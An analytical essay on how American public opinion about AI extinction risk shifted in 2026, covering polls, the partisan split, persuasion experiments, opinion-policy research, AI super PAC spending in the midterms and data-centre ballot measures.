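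Polls taken closer together would make it easier to tell what changed opinion, because fewer other events would fall between them. A pollster who had asked the same question in the first and third weeks of September would have had far fewer other causes to rule out than Quinnipiac, whose polls were six months apart. Reinterviewing the same people would also help. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this between early spring and summer 2026 and could return to the same panel, although its last interviews before the warnings were in July.

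The September polls also can't show whether concern faded, because they were all taken in the first few weeks after the warnings and no two of them asked the same question. Concern about extinction in YouGov's series fell by 10 points in the 20 months after the 2023 pause letter, which suggests some decline. This time, however, more has happened to keep the subject in the news, including further incidents and a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

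Pew Research Center's long-running series may provide the most useful evidence. If the share of people who are more concerned than excited about AI is still near 52% in 2027, the warnings probably had no lasting effect on general feeling about it. Pew's question doesn't mention extinction, so fear of extinction could still have changed.

### The new political split

Concern about extinction from AI has risen among liberals since 2023 but hardly changed among conservatives. In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. In the figures it published in September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were.

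The 19-point rise among liberals is too large to be due to chance. Even if each poll included only 250 liberals, the rise would be more than four standard errors. The 1-point fall among conservatives could easily be due to chance.

The split seems recent. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) concluded from an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults that AI was not a polarised issue, although supporters of the parties differed in how much they trusted scientists to look after the public's interests. That month Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and behaviour, surveyed Americans about 16 worries (Travis M. gives a longer account). Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, though conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination.

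Both of these surveys covered AI in general, so they might not have shown a partisan split over extinction. By early 2026 there was a modest split on a related question. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

YouGov's national figures also suggest that much of the rise among liberals came after April 2026. Liberals are about a quarter of American adults, so a 19-point rise among them would add nearly 5 points to the national total. But the total that April was 45%, about the same as in 2023. The other possibility is that moderates had become less worried by then.

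The size of the gap varies with the question.

| Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Politico*: at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters | 10 |
| *Politico*: pause development | 58% of Harris voters | 44% of Trump voters | 14 |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | 17 |
| AP-NORC: AI is developing too fast | 76% of Democrats | 54% of Republicans | 22 |
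| YouGov: risks of AI are very serious | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans | 24 |

These groups are not the same. Many conservatives are independents, for instance, and the *Politico* figures leave out people who didn't vote for Harris or Trump in 2024. Still, the parties differ less over what they want than over how things are going. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control and to protecting workers. They disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries. Harris and Trump voters were also equally likely to rate the risk to humanity as "almost certain".

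For example, Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque interviewed by the Associated Press, had "all the normal concerns" about AI and expected people to overuse it, but wasn't bothered by how fast it was moving. Saying in 2026 that AI is developing too fast is partly a criticism of the people in charge, and Republicans have more reason to avoid making it.

**Cues from party leaders.** Few people have time to study AI, so many may adopt the views of politicians they trust. Trump has said that the catastrophes critics describe "won't happen", and JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in 2025. Democrats lead most of the main bills on frontier AI. If voters follow these cues, conservatives should be less worried than liberals, and they now are.

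But conservatives' level of worry stayed the same after Trump took office. Defenders of this explanation can reply that alarming news would have raised conservatives' concern if Trump had not played down the danger. Republicans have also heard mixed messages, since Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon both want mandatory testing. That may be why Trump voters in the *Politico* poll preferred a pause by 44% to 40%, against the president's position.

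**Views of the president.** Liberals might worry more about AI because they don't trust Trump to control it. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI and 31% approved. If this explanation is right, each side should worry more when it is out of power. The 2023 figures support that only weakly, since conservatives were just 3 points more worried than liberals under President Biden. The gap may have been small because the Biden administration had not yet taken a clear position on extinction for opponents to react against.

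Two polls cannot separate the effect of AI news from the effect of Trump's presidency. Suppose the news raised everyone's concern by *c* points, and the presidency raised liberals' concern by *p* points and lowered conservatives' by the same amount. Then *c* + *p* = 19 for liberals and *c* − *p* = −1 for conservatives, which gives *c* = 9 and *p* = 10, so the news and the presidency mattered about equally. But the figures fit just as well if the news alarmed only liberals and the presidency had no effect.

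**Distrust of technology companies.** Liberals may have become more suspicious of AI firms as executives grew closer to the administration. In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Distrust had been growing on the right too. According to Gallup (2026), the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35%, the largest drop of any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting. If distrust of companies drove fear of extinction, conservatives' fear should have risen as well.

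Distrust therefore explains the public's general unease better than it explains the split. People can also reasonably distrust a company and still believe its executives when they say its product is dangerous, and the *Politico* answers on sincerity suggest that many people did.

Age probably contributes a little to the split, since adults under 30 are more liberal than older adults and more worried about the pace of AI. But they are a minority of both liberals and conservatives, so a change among them alone could not produce a 17-point gap. Trump's position seems the most likely main cause, whether people are following it or reacting against it. In that case, the split might narrow quickly if he changed his mind.

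### Experiments on persuasion

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that models trained on human writing might understand human values unusually well. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

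In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 leaving them unchanged.

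| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, which looks like a much bigger effect than the average rise of 6 points. The median jumped that far because people chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. A few people moving up from the 40–60% range was enough to move the median to the next range.

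The change was very unlikely to be due to chance. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the probability of at least 29 rises among 35 changes would be about 1 in 17,000. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of spending an hour in a room with people who took them seriously. Some participants may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, although the survey was anonymous. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk, and participants reported their prior familiarity with the arguments only after hearing them.

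The audience was also very unusual, since these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before the event, their median estimate was already 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, and 93% of attendees agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The result is encouraging for advocates who can get newcomers to listen for an hour, but most voters will never listen for that long. Nobody followed up to check whether the change lasted.

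The small drop among experts is too uncertain to interpret, because it comes from two people. Among the other groups, those who knew the arguments well moved least, presumably because they had already taken them into account. If the American public responds the same way, each round of warnings will persuade fewer people than the last unless it brings new evidence.

Randomised experiments supply the missing comparison group. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, reports the largest on this subject. It tests critics' common argument that talk of extinction draws concern away from harms AI is already doing, such as discrimination and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read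 headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, then measured their concern.

Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms. People in every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The September polls fit this result, since about as many Americans wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

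The experiments are strong evidence that fear of one danger does not reduce fear of another. They don't fully answer the critics, who often worry more about journalists, funders and legislators than about the public. A survey respondent can rate every danger as serious, but a Senate committee has a limited number of hearing days, and a day spent on extinction can't be spent on discrimination. The experiments also used headlines, which are much shorter than a real news campaign, and measured opinions almost immediately afterward.

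Other randomised tests have found small effects or none. Neither the Stephen Hawking passage in the 2018 survey nor YouGov's rewording of its pause question in 2023 made a detectable difference. A few sentences in a questionnaire seem to have little effect on people's views on policy, even though headlines can raise their concern.

Who delivers a message may matter more than what it contains. In experiments from 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked students to judge either a generous or a strict welfare policy. When he told them which party supported it, liberals backed even the strict policy if they thought Democrats did, and conservatives backed even the generous one if they thought Republicans did. Welfare was a familiar issue with established party positions. On AI, a party's endorsement might sway voters even more because many have no settled view, or it might fail to sway them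 because the parties themselves are divided.

A similar experiment could test the explanations for the new split. Researchers could randomly assign people to read Trump's statement that the dangers "won't happen", Amodei's warning or neither, then ask them about extinction immediately and again a month later. If Trump's statement made conservatives less worried, they would be following his cue, and if it made liberals more worried, they would be reacting against him. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect would require about 1,570 people in each group, so testing all three conditions separately among liberals and conservatives would take more than 9,000 people.

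## Does public concern turn into votes and laws?

Changing public opinion helps people who want to slow AI only if politicians respond to it. By October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more AI regulation and 12% wanted less, but no federal law limited frontier development. Political scientists have studied for decades how often public opinion becomes policy, and they disagree about whose opinions influence it.

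### What research on opinion and policy predicts

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied changes in opinion rather than levels. They identified 357 significant shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979 and compared each with what happened to government policy. In about a third of the cases, policy did not change. When it did, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, and more often when the shift was large. Chance alone would produce a match about half the time, so the effect is real but modest. Some of the matches may also reflect events that moved both opinion and policy.

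If Page and Shapiro are right, a majority in favour of slower AI development is a reason to expect a new policy only if it is growing. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025, to 66%. That is about the smallest change Page and Shapiro would have counted as a shift in opinion.

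Three decades later, Page reached a gloomier conclusion with Martin Gilens. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) covers 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. For each one, they estimated the views of middle-income Americans and of those richer than 90% of the population, and recorded which major interest groups supported or opposed it. The affluent and the organised groups each had a clear influence on the outcome. After accounting for both, Gilens and Page found that the average citizen's views had almost no influence. Even proposals with 80% public support became policy only about 43% of the time.

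Critics replied that the rich and the middle class usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the statistical method tended to underestimate the influence of middle-income people. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. On those, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens's side can answer that people have little power of their own if they get what they want only when richer people agree.

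The 2014 findings suggest that Congress will pass AI rules that companies can accept, such as audits and disclosure, and resist limits on development. Affluent Americans own most of the shares that a slowdown would hurt. But the AI industry is divided, and opposing organised groups partly cancel each other out, which might give everyone else more influence. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards, but at the historical rate of 43%, such a proposal would still be slightly more likely to fail than to pass.

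Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) explains why demand for action may not last. In this model, people have a preferred level of policy, P\*, and compare it with the level they think they have, P. Their demand for more is the difference:

R = P\* − P

Suppose voters want AI regulation at 60 on a scale of 100 and think it is now at 20, so their demand for more is 40. If Congress passes a law that moves regulation to 40, demand falls to 20, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Because demand depends on what voters notice, a well-publicized reporting law could lower demand for pacing without slowing any company.

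Demand for regulation rose in 2026 even as the government began restricting models, whereas Wlezien's model predicts that demand falls as regulation increases. This one rise cannot refute the model, because pollsters seldom directly measure the level of regulation voters want (P\*), which may have risen faster than the level they got. Few voters can have followed an export control letter or an unpublished voluntary agreement, so the new restrictions may also have had little effect on demand.

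### How highly voters rank AI

Under most of these theories, opinion has more influence when people care about the issue. In *The Argument*'s national poll of 3,008 registered voters, from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% said it was likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that a quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and did not rank AI as a priority. That is about nine in ten of those who thought it was likely (25 ÷ 27).

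The remaining 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. Since 27% expected extinction and 6% ranked AI highly, the overlap would be 1.6% if the two answers were unrelated, which is indistinguishable from 2% when figures are rounded to whole points. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have made people hardly any more likely to call it a leading issue. Most of the 6% who did so must have had other reasons.

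The article's title says these voters "don't care", which is a stronger claim than the poll supports. Some may expect extinction in a century but worry about this month's rent, or may think no politician can prevent extinction. Others probably chose "likely" without holding much of a belief.

AI did become more important to people later in the year. Navigator, which advises progressives, asks Americans to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on.

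| When Navigator asked | AI among the top five |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 11% |
| September 2026 | 16% |
| Early October 2026 | 21% |

This was the largest rise of any issue Navigator tested in 2026, too large to be chance, and it put AI level with crime and taxes. But 61% chose inflation, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% healthcare. An issue can also get into someone's top five easily, and much more easily than into their top two. The rise continued in the weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, but campaigns were also spending heavily on advertisements about data centres in those weeks.

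When Navigator asked people for their two greatest concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security. That option included scams and cyberattacks as well as weapons and threats to humanity, so the result doesn't show how many were thinking of catastrophe.

Neither party has yet persuaded voters that it would handle AI better. The AP-NORC poll of late September found that few Americans thought either one had an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Politicians usually prefer to campaign on issues where voters already trust their side, so both parties have a reason to focus on other issues. But the first party to gain voters' trust on AI could be the only one with an advantage on it.

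The parties in Congress differ little on AI safety, even though their voters increasingly disagree about extinction. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) draws on a scorecard that rates every member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). On average, Democrats and Republicans scored about the same on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. They differed only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

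People are also unsure who should regulate AI. Navigator let respondents pick up to three bodies they would most trust to do it, and 48% chose independent experts outside government and the industry. A third chose a new federal agency, while 21% chose AI companies and 21% chose an international organisation. The federal bills of December 2026 would give such experts a role, but under an agency that most respondents did not pick.

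### Money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry spent more on the 2026 elections than ever before, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. These super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has close links to Anthropic. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Each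 network has one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge, working from federal filings, puts their combined spending on Bores slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on all the primaries.

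Bores lost, although the side that supported him spent nearly twice as much on the race as its rival. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so the result is weak evidence of whether voters liked the RAISE Act. Leading the Future kept one of the law's authors out of Congress, but the seat went to another supporter of regulation. Other legislators may have learned that sponsoring an AI bill can lead opponents to spend millions of dollars attacking them.

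After June, Leading the Future became much more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers he interviewed thought the committees had realised how unpopular AI was. In October Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

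If those observers are right, public opinion affected the election before anyone voted, by making the industry's support a liability. The best example is South Carolina, where Annie Andrews attacked her Senate opponent, Darline Graham, as "Data Center Darline". In the table, "light" means the side that wants light regulation and "strict" means the side that wants stronger rules.

| Contest | AI money | Result |
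|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Light: $4.8 million for Graham (R) | Andrews (D) won, 51.1% to 46.7% |
| Florida 25, House | Light: $260,000 for Moskowitz (D). Strict: $857,000 for Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana 1, House | Light: $590,000 for Flint (R) | Flint conceded to Forstag (D) |
| North Carolina 1, House | Light: $509,000 for Buckhout (R) in the primary. Strict: $612,000 against her | Davis (D) won |
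| Colorado 8, House | Strict: $600,000 against Evans (R) | Rutinel (D) won |
| Alabama 2, House | Strict: $960,000 for Marques (R) in the primary | Figures (D) won |
| Nebraska, Senate | Strict: about $270,000 for Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Several of these sums come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). White also runs the tracker that produced the $79 million total. Both sides won some contests and lost others, and party explains the results better than AI does. Democrats took control of Congress, and the only Republican to win any of these seven contests was in Nebraska, against an independent. Each network lost nearly every time it backed a Republican and won when it backed a Democrat or attacked a Republican.

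### Whether AI decided any contest in November

AI clearly decided some local votes. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that voters in ten states voted on 47 local measures about data centres on 3 November, and that the side favouring restrictions won 46. Other trackers counted 40 wins in 41 measures. In Wilmington, Ohio, the council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot and overturned them by about 80%, even though the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

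Whether data centres decided who won any seat is much harder to establish, and the answer varies with how pollsters ask.

| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were crucial | About 25% |
| NBC, October | AI data centres were the country's most important issue | 3% |
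| TrueDot, 29 October | Data centres were the most important issue in their vote | 3% |

TrueDot's poll, which OpenAI paid for, included an experiment that helps to explain the gap. TrueDot randomly split 1,952 registered voters in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and followed up only with people who said yes. Only 33% of that half said data centres had influenced their vote. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the 24-point difference is far too large to be chance. It suggests that the NBC question produced a high number.

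Voters also considered many other issues important. In NBC's exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, and 89% said the same of the cost of living. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy.

Ohio's Senate race is the closest thing to a test, because data centres were prominent there and the result was fairly close. Sherrod Brown called Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. For data centres to have decided the race, about 2.5% of voters would have had to switch from Husted to Brown because of them. Nationally, 3% called data centres their most important issue, so if Ohio were typical, almost all of those voters would have had to be people who would otherwise have supported Husted.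 Ohio was probably not typical, since it had 21 of the 47 local measures, but a national swing towards the Democrats is still a simpler explanation for Brown's win.

Several commentators think the issue did help the Democrats. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that it featured in the platforms of Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by survey researchers, suggests that links to an unpopular industry may have hurt Republicans. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records as AI boosters. That is striking only if boosters were much less common among House Republicans overall. If four in five were boosters, 15 chosen at random would include about 12.

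However, Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). The article still argues that the issue mattered, and suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats little to attack. Candidates in difficult races may also have been the most likely to raise the subject.

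In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republican voters opposed a data centre in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. A party faces little pressure on an issue when people who disagree with it vote for it anyway. There is no good evidence that AI decided any federal or statewide contest in November, and none at all that fear of AI catastrophe did.

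### Waiting for a crisis or a leader

Some people think public concern about AI will start to matter politically once something triggers it. *The Argument*'s data director, Lakshya Jain, compares AI to abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it in 2022. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs fears that it will take a crisis for concern about AI to have a similar effect.

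The political scientist V. O. Key wrote in 1961 about "latent opinion", meaning views that voters are not acting on but might if someone gave them cause. A politician who expects voters to start acting on those views has a reason to act early. On this theory, an issue that only 6% of voters rank highly can still constrain officials.

Public concern about AI constrained politicians very little from 2023 to 2025. In a June 2024 poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to AI over moving as fast as possible to beat other countries, TIME reported. The poll's sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, described the careful option as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, which few people would oppose. Even allowing for that wording, Republican leaders cannot have feared their voters much, because the next month they promised in their platform to repeal President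 Biden's executive order on AI. Nothing suggests that this lost them votes.

The comparison with abortion also has a weakness. Everyone knew who had ended *Roe*, and people in many states lost a right almost at once. After an AI disaster, politicians would argue about the cause, and voters who blamed terrorists might want stronger AI for defence.

A political leader could give voters a choice on catastrophic AI risk even without a disaster. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Greg Abbott for governor of Texas, promised to halt approvals of new data centres, which gave the many people who disliked them a way to vote on the issue. No candidate for major office in 2026 campaigned as prominently on loss of control of AI. The 2028 presidential primaries will be a better test, because candidates from the same party need issues on which to differ.

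### Jobs, children and data centres

Other campaigners would leave extinction out of most public appeals. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab published a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. The group scored each harm on an index of how willing people were to act on it. Environmental damage scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58, and human extinction scored lowest at 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as opinion.

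The same difference appears in political action. About 300 people attended the largest protest that PauseAI, a group campaigning about extinction, had held, in London in February 2026. A petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws failed in 2025 mainly because of worry about children, artists and states' rights.

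People mobilise most readily against a harm that is near, specific and possible to stop. Lundry found the same pattern in data-centre politics. In one Stockton University survey, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Extinction is far from a local harm, so it may mobilise people less. The British trial's findings may not apply to Americans, though, and the trial predates the warnings and incidents of summer 2026.

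Laws tend to address the harm that prompted them. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% named higher electricity bills and 15% named harms from AI. A legislator can satisfy the larger group by making data centres pay for their own power, without restricting which AI models companies train. Husted had sponsored a bill along those lines.

### Persuading officials

People who favor concentrating on officials can cite most of what Washington did in 2026 as evidence. The June export controls followed a conversation between Amazon's chief executive and the Treasury secretary, and no public campaign had pushed for them. The White House accord came within three weeks of Amodei's first essay. In Britain, a team of three at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. These examples are what one would expect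 from Gilens and Page's findings.

But both sides have access to officials. In May, David Sacks helped stop the signing of an executive order by phoning the president. The British parliamentarians have not yet produced a law. A policy that only officials care about is also easy to abandon, as the repeal of Biden's order showed. Persuading officials is probably the faster way to get a measure adopted, but public support matters more for keeping it, because a later president has to consider how voters would react to a repeal.

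The two approaches compete for money and staff, but each makes up for a weakness in the other. A senator convinced privately by an expert may still vote against a bill that donors dislike, unless voters will notice. Angry voters rarely specify policy details, such as which training runs an inspector should examine, but experts can supply them.

### Badly aimed rules

Mass campaigns could produce rules, such as data-centre bans, that do nothing to prevent catastrophe or make it more likely. A ban in one town mostly moves the building to another. Bans across much of the country might delay frontier AI by making compute scarcer, but they would restrict a hospital storing scans as much as a company training a dangerous model. They could also push companies to build abroad, where American inspectors would have less access.

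In November, ten advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centres averaged 81% for restriction. Five measures that set up a procedure without mentioning data centres, such as a public vote on any large development, averaged 51% support. Limits on frontier AI would consist largely of procedures, including audits, reporting thresholds and waiting periods. These results give some reason to think voters would find such limits less appealing than a ban.

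In Perry, Ohio, however, 87% of voters approved a measure to let hyperscale data centres seek a tax break only after posting a bond. Voters there accepted a condition instead of a ban when it was clear what the condition was meant to control. A rule requiring outside inspectors before a company uses AI to build more powerful AI could perhaps be put to voters just as clearly.

Under Wlezien's model, state restrictions on data centres could make a law on frontier AI development harder to pass, a risk that campaigners seldom mention. Voters who see the restrictions may conclude that the government has dealt with AI, and their demand for regulation would then fall.
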